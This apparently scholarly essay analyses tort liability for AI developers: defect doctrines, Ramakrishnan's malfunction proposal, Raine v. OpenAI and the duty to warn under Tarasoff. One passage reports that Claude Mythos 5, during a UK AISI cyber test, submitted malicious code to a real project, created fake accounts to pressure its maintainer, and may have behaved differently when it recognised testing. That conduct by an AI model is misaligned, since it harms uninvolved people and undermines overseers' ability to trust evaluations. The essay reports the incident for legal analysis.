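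No court appears to have accepted this argument as of December 2026, and it has a serious weakness. Every copy of a given model has the same weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A cracked bottle differs from millions of sound ones, but the bomber used the same model as everyone else. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers models that encourage suicide or endorse a psychotic user's delusions. He thinks these malfunctions are probably not manufacturing defects, because courts generally reserve that term for flaws in the construction of a particular item. A flaw in the whole product line is a design defect. Sharkey counts ChatGPT as a product partly because everyone gets the same code, but that uniformity also makes its faults look like design defects, which is awkward for plaintiffs.

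The objection isn't conclusive. If a factory uses the wrong steel in every car it builds one year, all the cars depart from the drawings, and the wording of section 2(a) doesn't require a sound car for comparison. Of the reasons OpenAI gives for its models' departures from the Model Spec, the one most like this factory error is that training can accidentally teach the wrong thing. A rule that OpenAI has written but not yet trained into the model is less like a factory error, because the company released the model it meant to release, knowing that the rule might not work yet.

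The developer could also reply that its model is probabilistic, and that everybody knows it will sometimes err. A chatbot usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones, so it might refuse a request 999 times and comply once. But bottlers also know that a few bottles will crack, and they are liable for those bottles anyway. A bad answer is like a cracked bottle only if the answer, and not the model, is the product. An answer is made of words, so calling it the product would put the claim on the wrong side of Conway's distinction.

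A better defense is that a specification states an aim, not a design. A bottle's design drawing specifies the thickness of the glass, and the factory can measure each bottle against it. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, and Anthropic's constitution mostly describes a character. A developer could say that its real design consists of the training data, the training method and the weights they produced, and that the released model matched this design exactly. On that view, hardly anything would count as a manufacturing defect, except perhaps a server that loaded a corrupted copy of the weights. The defense is most convincing for rules that call for judgment and least convincing for rules that are easy to check, such as the one against helping someone who has just said he is building a bomb.

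The blueprint argument would also reward developers for keeping their rules vague. A company that published precise rules would be strictly liable for harm whenever its model broke one, but plaintiffs would have little to compare a competitor's model with if its rules were vague. They could look for the intended design in the competitor's internal documents, but a company that expected this could keep those vague too.

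### How often models break their rules

How often a model breaks its rules matters to this dispute, because a fault that testers can reproduce looks more like part of the design than an isolated flaw.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, includes results for the older GPT-4o. When tested with requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The longer conversations were designed to be difficult, so the remaining 26.5% doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. The tests also measured compliance with OpenAI's content policies, not with the whole Model Spec. But a developer that tested only single prompts would have seen no failures. In suits such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, the alleged harm also occurred in long conversations.

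*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own published guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The graders were AI models, including models from the developer whose rules were being tested, so that developer could not easily dismiss the result as an outsider's misreading.

A much more serious departure occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says that no harm resulted. Anthropic, which asks Claude in its constitution to be honest,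 called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the testers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said that it would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing the test.

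The model attacked again when the testers recreated the conditions, which suggests that every copy shares the tendency. If someone had been hurt, it would therefore have been hard to call the attack a manufacturing defect.

### Malfunction as evidence of carelessness

A plaintiff can sometimes prove that a product was defective without saying what kind of defect it had. Suppose a new car's steering locks on the way home from the dealer, and the crash destroys the mechanism. Under section 3 of the *Restatement*, a jury may infer that the car was defective if such an accident ordinarily results from a defect and other causes were not solely to blame. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine, and Ramakrishnan reports that many states accept it. A specification could help the passer-by even if it isn't a blueprint, because it is evidence that the model did something its developer never wanted.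 She would have more trouble if the bomber had tricked the model, since the developer could then argue that the trick caused the harm.

The malfunction doctrine applies only to products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed. Ramakrishnan points out that this excludes models stolen from the developer's servers and models the developer uses only internally. He is also unsure whether courts should classify AI models as products. He would therefore apply the doctrine in negligence law, which clearly already covers AI developers.

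In an ordinary negligence case, the passer-by might spend years demanding documents and paying experts to show that the developer was careless. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, she could reach a jury by showing that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, and the jury could find the developer careless on that evidence alone. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. In a stronger version, which Ramakrishnan also considers, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. In either version, she would still have to show that the malfunction caused her injury.

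He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a human agent might and the act would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as committing a crime. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of other people. Neither definition mentions a model specification, so a developer could not avoid liability by writing fewer rules. But a published rule could help show what people expected, since someone who has read that a chatbot will not help with bombs can reasonably expect it to refuse.

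The proposal also has to deal with purely financial loss, which negligence law covers only in narrow circumstances, unlike bodily injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and begins to say intelligent-sounding things about the markets. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader. Under existing doctrine, a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent is in much the same position with respect to the agent's developer, however careless the developer was. Ramakrishnan would close this gap with a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort, such as fraud, if a comparable human did it.

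He bases this duty partly on voluntary commitments in which many developers told governments they would guard against such behavior. He argues that they should not be able to deny the responsibility later. He concedes that this stretches the usual legal principle, because a victim may never have heard of the commitment, let alone relied on it. A developer's specification might support a similar argument, though a company that calls its document a target has promised less than one that makes a commitment to a government.

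Strict liability for these malfunctions might be simpler, and Ramakrishnan is open to it for egregious cases, but he worries about disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no legal incentive to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company by persuading a jury that it was careful.

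A rule that makes carelessness easier to prove can also leave the public less informed, because plaintiffs who can win by showing only what the model did have less reason to investigate what the company knew. Ramakrishnan thinks they will investigate anyway, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages. He also doubts that every victim could find an expert to explain the evidence, since many people who understand these models used to work for leading developers or depend on them for access.

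The British incident would probably count as a malfunction, because a person who knowingly submitted malicious code to someone else's project would be doing something seriously unlawful. The incident caused no harm, so there is nothing to sue over, but suppose the code had destroyed a company's files. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the company could get its case to a jury by proving what the model did and that this caused the loss. Anthropic could respond with its training and testing records, and could point out that the test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off. The model's separate statements that such attacks are harmful would help Anthropic less. They suggest that training had taught the model the right answer, but a developer that tested only whether the model gave that answer would have missed the attack.

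## When the written rules are said to be the defect

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family argues that the rules themselves were dangerous, whereas the passer-by would argue that the model broke a good rule. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it, and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the parents in October, put the Model Spec at the center of the case. The parents allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family. OpenAI denies liability, arguing in part that Adam misused the product, and no court has decided who is right.

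The Raines allege a design defect, so it doesn't hurt their case that every copy of GPT-4o was the same. On their theory the Model Spec is part of the faulty design, and they don't need to show that GPT-4o departed from it.

### The alleged sequence

According to the Raines, OpenAI weakened its rules twice. They allege that from July 2022 its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec, under which the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" when a user raises mental health. On February 12, 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI revised the Model Spec. The Raines allege that this revision moved self-harm from the list of "disallowed content", which still included copyright, to the heading "Take extra care in risky situations".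 They contend that OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged.

The Raines also allege that the rules contradicted each other. ChatGPT had to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but it also had to "assume best intentions" and could not ask users to clarify their intent. It had to keep talking about self-harm without encouraging it. The Raines say OpenAI cut short its safety review to launch GPT-4o sooner, which left no time to find and fix the conflicts.

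### What the archived rules required

The Raines read the 2022 guidelines too broadly. The passage they rely on concerns requests for "inappropriate content", and its self-harm category covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. A request for self-harm instructions fits that description, but a teenager's message that life feels meaningless does not, so the passage did not require ChatGPT to refuse to talk to him.

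It also seems to be addressed to a person writing example answers rather than to ChatGPT, since it tells the reader to "still take on a task" but to have the assistant refuse. This fits with *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which describes the document as guidance for fine-tuning, the further training of a model on selected examples. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December 2022, so the July text alone cannot prove that one rule held until May 2024.

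The Raines quote OpenAI's *Model Spec* (May 2024) accurately but omit the next sentence, which refers to "a relevant rule against enabling or encouraging self-harm". Under that rule the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and in the accompanying example it declines a request for suicide methods. OpenAI therefore kept a duty to refuse dangerous requests and set out a separate duty to listen to people in distress.

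The Raines also reverse the ranking when they treat the ban on encouragement as secondary to the instruction to stay in the conversation. Users and deployers could override that instruction because it was a default, but they could not override the ban, which was a rule.

Their account of the February 2025 changes is fairer. In the first Model Spec, the self-harm rule was under "Don't provide information hazards", next to the rule on weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI then classed information hazards as disallowed content and moved self-harm to the section with the milder heading. A jury might well ask why the list of disallowed content included song lyrics but not suicide.

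But the wording under the new heading was as strict as before. Self-harm got its own entry, "Do not encourage self-harm", with the same "must not" and the highest level of authority. The rule against helping someone build a bomb is under the same heading, so "extra care" evidently included refusing. The move also has an innocent explanation, since a commentary on the first draft, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, had recommended separating self-harm from catastrophic weapons because they call for different degrees of strictness.

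The Raines argue that the new rules were weak, quoting a neighboring entry that tells the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Its examples involve gas leaks and unsteady scaffolding. The *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the Raines' amended case, argues that the word "imminent" allowed ChatGPT to discuss suicide methods as long as death was not happening at that moment. The self-harm entry does not make refusal depend on whether harm is imminent. The rules also still prohibited detailed steps for activities that "could harm people", which they classed as information hazards.

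The contradiction claim doesn't fit the texts well either. The ban on asking about intent appears in the February 2025 entry on illicit behavior. It covers unclear requests that no other rule forbids, and another rule did forbid helping with self-harm. Haste before the May 2024 launch can't explain the ban, because the May 2024 draft encouraged the assistant to ask questions when a request was unclear. The Raines also allege that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore what Adam had already revealed and assume innocent intent each time, but the February text instructed the model to consider context, including a user's history where available.

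Part of the criticism is still valid. The two duties are logically compatible, since a person can refuse to help a friend with self-harm and still keep talking to the friend. But training that strongly rewards warmth and continued conversation could make a model refuse less reliably. The February text also includes the instruction "never change or quit the conversation", with no exception for a conversation that is doing harm. The contradiction claim is strongest when it is about how these instructions affected the model in training, and the Raines would need OpenAI's internal records to prove that.

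They would need the same records to show that the changes reached the model Adam used. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts of the document drew on earlier training guidance, and it planned to give the document to the people who produce training data. A text published five days before a model's launch can hardly have reprogrammed that model, unless OpenAI had already been training on the same rules internally. OpenAI could also have applied the text in later updates.

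The timing of Adam's decline is ambiguous too. The Raines allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and the *News Alert* puts the share with self-harm language at 1.6% in January and 17% in April. These increases are equally consistent with a harmful change in February and with Adam's condition worsening for other reasons. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods in January, so the February revision cannot have started those discussions.

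### Reasons for staying in the conversation

OpenAI had a defensible reason for telling its models to stay in the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes ChatGPT as a "supportive space" that can guide people to friends, family or a mental health professional. Someone who mentions suicide for the first time and reads "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and tell nobody else. As long as the person keeps writing, the model has another chance to persuade them to call someone. Both early editions of the Model Spec list wrong answers to a suicidal user, including changing the subject and curtly saying that the assistant is not a therapist before giving a hotline number.

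A chatbot can stay in a conversation and still refuse requests in it. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company trains ChatGPT to decline to help with self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States.

The Raines cite a September 2025 open letter in which a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately respond to any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human, cannot give the needed support, and wants the person to contact someone they trust or a crisis line.

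The case for staying in the conversation also depends on the model remaining reliable. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A trained counselor does not usually become more dangerous after 300 messages, but if a model does, a rule that it must never leave will keep the most talkative users with it when it is least reliable. This seems to me the most serious objection to the 2025 text, and it would apply even if OpenAI's motives were good.

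### California's two tests for a design defect

The California Supreme Court set out the state's two tests for a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can prove a defect under either one. The case arose after falling lumber injured a man operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Edelson PC argues that nobody expects a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then help him toward suicide, or its safety features to weaken in normal use. The test gives plaintiffs a large advantage because a manufacturer cannot defeat it by showing that the design has benefits.

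But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the same court restricted the test to cases in which people know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. Most people don't know how a language model should balance warmth against refusal over months of conversation, but they may still be sure that it should not help a child to die. The Raines would benefit from keeping this part of their case simple, because the more they say about training, the more it sounds like a question for experts.

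The other test weighs risk against benefit. The plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement*, the plaintiff must instead show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In California a claim can succeed without proof of an alternative design, though such proof helps the plaintiff considerably.

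The benefits to weigh include those to everyone else in distress. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports an estimate that 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users have conversations related to mental health. In filings published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), plaintiffs put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 700 million in August 2025. These figures imply roughly 500,000 to 1 million people a week. OpenAI could argue that a rule that helped most of them was good, even if it failed terribly in some cases. It would have to prove this, and people who felt better after a conversation rarely leave evidence of it.

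Both tests apply only if ChatGPT is a product, which the California courts have yet to decide.

### The old rule as a safer design

Plaintiffs often have to pay engineers to design a hypothetical safer product, and the manufacturer's experts then argue that it would not have worked. Plaintiffs can avoid much of this dispute if they can point to an earlier, stricter version of the manufacturer's own rules. If ChatGPT used to refuse, then refusal was technically possible and affordable, and OpenAI could still attract users. The Raines argue that the old refusal rule was a feasible and obvious alternative, and that OpenAI still used hard refusals for copyright. They also allege that OpenAI's detection software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, so the company could have used those flags to interrupt the conversation.

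The Raines' copyright comparison proves less than they want. They say OpenAI ends conversations over copyright, but in the Model Spec's examples the assistant declines one request, and the user can still ask for something else. They also give two dates for when OpenAI dropped the refusal rule, May 2024 in one paragraph and February 2025 in another. The discrepancy matters because they need to identify an actual earlier design and show that it would probably have saved Adam.

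A sentence in a guideline is not enough for that. The Raines would have to show that earlier models actually refused, including late in long conversations. And because the February 2025 rules already forbade helping with self-harm, OpenAI can ask why a model that broke this rule would have obeyed the older one. The best answer is probably that a flat refusal is easier to train and harder to wear down, since it cuts off the long exchange in which the safeguards weaken. This answer is harder for the Raines to give because they rely on the weakening of safeguards in their negligence claim but elsewhere call it a "distraction" from OpenAI's deliberate removal of the rule. Plaintiffs may plead alternative theories, but these two require different evidence.

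The old rule may not even be the best alternative for the Raines to propose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three policies would have these effects over a year:

| Policy | Deaths prevented | Deaths contributed to | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in the conversation | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Refuse to discuss suicide | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay, then hand over to a person as warning signs build | 95 | 3 | 92 |

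If refusal were the only alternative, OpenAI could defend its design by pointing to the 70 additional lives it saved, but that defense fails against a design with a handover. The Raines ask for more than the old refusals, including automatic shutdowns with referrals to real help, and this part of their case doesn't depend on what the 2022 guidelines meant.

### A removed rule as evidence of intent

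A company that removes a safeguard presumably knew what the safeguard was for, whereas one that never had it may have overlooked the danger. This is why the *News Alert* describes the amended complaint as moving the case "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

The description somewhat overstates the complaint. The Raines' seven claims are for strict liability and negligence (each for design and for warnings), unfair competition, wrongful death, and the losses Adam suffered before he died. None of them requires proof that OpenAI meant to hurt anyone. The Raines allege that OpenAI intentionally changed the rules, and this allegation mainly serves to support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

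Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages for malice, which includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The plaintiff must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. Against a corporation, the plaintiff must also connect the conduct to an officer, director or manager with real authority over company policy. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel system because there was evidence that managers knew of cheap fixes and decided against them. The Raines want a jury to see the Model Spec's revisions as the same kind of decision.

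The published texts only partly support the Raines' case. In February 2025 OpenAI listed "providing self-harm instructions" as an example of how a model could do harm by obeying a user, which is good evidence that it knew of the danger. But OpenAI listed it as a harm to prevent and kept a top-level rule against it. The Raines reply that the company knew this rule did not work in long conversations. If they can prove that, the rule will help OpenAI much less.

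The Raines' paragraphs on the rule changes infer OpenAI's motive from timing and the growth in use, and quote no internal message explaining the reason for the changes. An email that recommended dropping refusals because they shortened sessions would be strong evidence of malice. If the records instead contain advice from clinicians that suicidal people need someone to listen, the malice claim would probably fail, although the design claim could still succeed.

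### Later changes as evidence

The May 2024 and February 2025 revisions came before Adam's death, so the rules about later repairs don't exclude them from evidence. Those rules cover changes made after an injury, because a jury may treat a repair as an admission of fault, and companies that expect this may put off repairs.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. A judge may admit evidence of the measure for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes its feasibility. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code is narrower because it mentions only negligence and culpable conduct.

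In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability. The plaintiff blamed his accident on an aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to a stronger metal. The court allowed the jury to hear about the switch. It doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unrepaired and risk many more lawsuits just to keep evidence out of one case.

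In Raine, a later tightening of the rules can help prove strict liability but not negligence, and probably not malice. The jury would hear the evidence once and be told to use it only for strict liability, which is hard to do.

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that emerge over a whole conversation. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, experts found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired responses about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. A federal court would not normally let a jury hear either fact as proof of a defect. But if OpenAI argued there that a safer GPT-4o had been impossible, the court could admit both facts. OpenAI therefore has good reason to concede that a safer version was possible and argue about benefits instead.

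Not every later revision counts as a safety measure. In October 2025, days after the amended complaint, OpenAI issued an edition that replaced the February text's "refusal or extra caution" with "refusal or safe completion". A judge would have to decide whether the new wording would have made the death less likely. Neither evidence rule excludes evidence that a company loosened its restrictions, such as Altman's announcement that month that OpenAI would relax those it had imposed because of mental health concerns, though a judge might exclude the announcement as irrelevant.

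*Ault*'s reasoning fits OpenAI well, since a company with hundreds of millions of users and a growing number of lawsuits has strong reasons to improve its rules regardless of evidence law. It has weaker reasons to publish them, because if it worries about how its revisions will look in court, it could restrict its model just as much and release less of the text.

### Where the cases stand

*Raine* is now one of the coordinated California cases, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination on February 3, 2026. OpenAI supported it, and the Raines, who had sued before the other plaintiffs, opposed it. Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. In the meantime, the Superior Court of California required the parties to keep negotiating over outstanding evidence requests but barred motions to enforce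 them. This set the Raines back because much of their case depends on OpenAI's internal records.

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that his family was spying on him. Her estate's suit in state court is part of JCCP 5431. His estate filed a related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, in federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause *Lyons* in favor of the state case, and he refused on April 13, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

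The ruling went against OpenAI only on procedure. Seeborg decided that the state case might not resolve every issue in the federal one, but did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective or whether ChatGPT is a product. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that a failure to warn depends on what the defendants knew, and that the risk to Soelberg "may not be the same risk" as the risk to his mother. Plaintiffs can therefore use a specification's rule on self-harm as good evidence that OpenAI knew its users might harm themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI foresaw danger to a user's relatives.

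*Lyons* could also turn out differently because of the evidence rules. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 even to claims under state law, so the jury in *Lyons* might never hear about safety changes that the jury in the mother's case could consider.

As of December 2026, no court in the OpenAI cases appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether the First Amendment protects its answers, or whether Section 230 applies. Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide, fits poorly with answers that the company's own model composes. In a federal court in Florida, the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law announced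 three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

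## Written rules as evidence of negligence, and the duty to report dangerous users

A negligence claim does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. The passer-by would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and her lawyers would want to see every relevant rule it had written. These would include the model specification and the rules for employees, such as when reviewers of flagged conversations should call the police.

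### A company's own rules in court

American courts usually let jurors see a defendant's internal rules, but only as evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle relied on Wal-Mart's employee manual, which told staff how to deal with spills. The trial judge told jurors they could treat the manual as evidence of the care that Wal-Mart itself recognized as ordinary. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the legal standard is what a reasonable store would do, and a cautious company may demand more of its staff than the law requires. The jury could still see the manual. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court likewise treated a police department's driving rules as evidence of due care in a case about a patrol car's fatal collision.

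Courts treat technical standards in much the same way. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed a fairly small sample of reported decisions on technologies from railroads to digital platforms. They conclude, "Compliance is almost never conclusive; noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself." A standard's weight depends largely on what a party wants it to prove, whether it covers the defendant and the risk, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time.

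The rule against helping with bombs is good evidence that the developer foresaw the danger, but much weaker evidence that it was careless. Wal-Mart's manual was written for employees who could have mopped the floor. No employee decided to help the bomber, so the passer-by's lawyers would have to show that the company was careless earlier, in how it trained, tested or released the model. If tests had shown that the model broke the rule in one conversation out of fifty, and the company released it without further work, the lawyers could present that to a jury as evidence of carelessness. A rule for staff is more like the manual. If it required reviewers to refer a bomb threat within a day, and a reviewer left one unread for a week, the jury could compare the reviewer's conduct with the rule.

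In many states, breaking a safety statute meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred is negligence in itself, or is at least presumed to be. Breaking a specification has no such effect, because no legislature adopted it.

A developer may also defend itself by arguing that it followed industry practice. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is often reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts ultimately decide what care is required.

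So few companies make the leading AI models that two or three specifications are already some evidence of custom. A developer that had no rule against helping with bombs would look careless beside OpenAI and Anthropic. But if every developer waited until an attack was imminent before calling the police, a jury could still decide under *The T.J. Hooper* that all of them waited too long. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be wary of treating AI standards as safe harbors because companies are writing them unusually early, before engineers have settled on good practice or learned much from accidents.

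### Taking on a protective task

A person usually has no legal duty to rescue a drowning stranger, but anyone who starts a rescue must carry it out with reasonable care. Section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older edition of the summary of American tort law, applies this rule to anyone who undertakes a service needed to protect another person. The protected person can recover for physical harm if careless performance increased the risk or if the harm came from relying on the service. Section 324A extends this protection to third parties, such as a tenant hurt in an elevator that the landlord's inspector had carelessly passed. It also allows recovery for careless performance when the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim.

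In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug and its barge ran aground after a lighthouse lamp went out. The Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse there. The U.S. Supreme Court held that once the Coast Guard did, and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the lamp working or warn them that it had failed.

A developer that scans conversations for threats, has employees read the worst ones and says that it notifies the police has arguably taken on a protective task too. But a victim would need to prove increased risk or reliance, and California's courts are strict about this. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a man hurt at a dangerous intersection sued companies that had been slow to install traffic signals there. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous. By the same reasoning, a developer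 that reads a threat and does nothing leaves the intended victims no worse off than if nobody had read it.

Reliance is not much easier to prove. A plaintiff would have to show that the police, or a school, did less to protect people because they trusted the developer to warn them. Probably very few police forces have ever relied on OpenAI's review team the way sailors rely on a lighthouse. This could change as developers publicize their referrals.

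### Whether strict rules backfire

Like the blueprint argument, using a company's rules as evidence of carelessness seems to punish companies that write strict rules. Suppose one developer's handbook tells reviewers to report every credible threat within 24 hours, while a rival has no handbook. If both miss the same kind of threat, only the first developer's victims can show the jury a broken rule. A lawyer may therefore advise the next client to write "reviewers may consider a referral" or nothing at all.

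The usual reply is that the rule is only evidence, and a judge can tell the jury so. The Indiana court thought this approach would encourage companies to follow best practices without turning them into legal norms. But jurors may not observe the distinction, because "they broke their own rule" is a simpler argument than any the defense can make about the objective standard of care.

A better reply is that the rival also faces legal risk. Its victims can use the first developer's handbook to show that a 24-hour rule was practical and that someone in the industry thought it necessary. The rival will also have trouble showing that its reviewers acted carefully if it never told them what to do. This reply works only while some companies keep writing strict rules. If every company's lawyers advise against them, plaintiffs will have to rely on expert witnesses.

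The objection also leaves out the harm that a good rule prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has no referral rule, and that ten users a year whom it could have reported attack someone. If each attack leads to a suit and the developer loses 30% of them, it loses three suits a year. It then adopts a strict rule, which prevents eight of the ten attacks but raises the plaintiffs' chance of winning to 80%. With two suits left, it loses an average of 1.6 a year, fewer than before. If the rule had prevented only five attacks, the developer would lose four suits a year, one more than before. So the worry is justified mainly for rules that a company writes down but fails to make effective, and there seems to be little reason to regret it if the law discourages those.

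A developer may still prefer to keep even an effective rule private, because a published rule may influence someone's decision to sue. A plaintiff can demand to see an internal rule only once a suit has begun.

### What the model may report and what the company may report

Both leading specifications tell the model not to go to the police on its own. OpenAI bars its models from whistleblowing, and Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to rule out, at least for now, reporting people's misconduct to outsiders without authorization. Anthropic allows that such reports could be right in principle, but it doubts that Claude's judgment is good enough and notes that society has not prepared for AI whistleblowers.

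These limits are sensible because a model often cannot distinguish a real plan from fiction, and a malicious user could trick it into sending armed officers to someone else's house.

Employees at both companies do report users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two reports by Anthropic. On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had not arrested him. About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she said she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, automated monitoring flagged the messages,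 a human team read them, and the company reported them. She now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat has to be. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet. The Florida case is a better guide to what the company does for strangers, because the intended victims in the San Francisco case were Anthropic's own staff, whom an employer has separate legal reasons to protect.

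A rule that stops the model from reporting therefore does not settle whether the company must report. A hospital can tell its receptionists never to call the police about a patient and leave that decision to the doctors. That rule divides work within the hospital and does not change what the hospital owes outsiders. Similarly, a developer could not defend itself against the passer-by's claim by pointing out that its model had obeyed the rule against whistleblowing. She could reply that, because the developer had barred the model from calling the police, it should have taken more care over whether to call them itself. Whether the developer had any duty to call the police depends on a different body of law.

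### The duty to protect in *Tarasoff*

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that he should be confined and notified the campus police, who found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her, and her parents sued.

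In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. People generally have no duty to control someone else or to warn those whom that person endangers. The court relied on an exception for someone who has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim, and held that a therapist's relationship with a patient is enough. It also wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," so confidentiality does not excuse therapists from this duty.

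The campus police also knew about Poddar, but the court held that they owed Tarasoff no such duty because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. So it isn't enough for the passer-by to prove that the developer knew what the bomber was planning.

California later wrote a version of the duty into its statutes. A therapist can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026) reports in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 more permit therapists to disclose threats, and four recognize no duty in any form.

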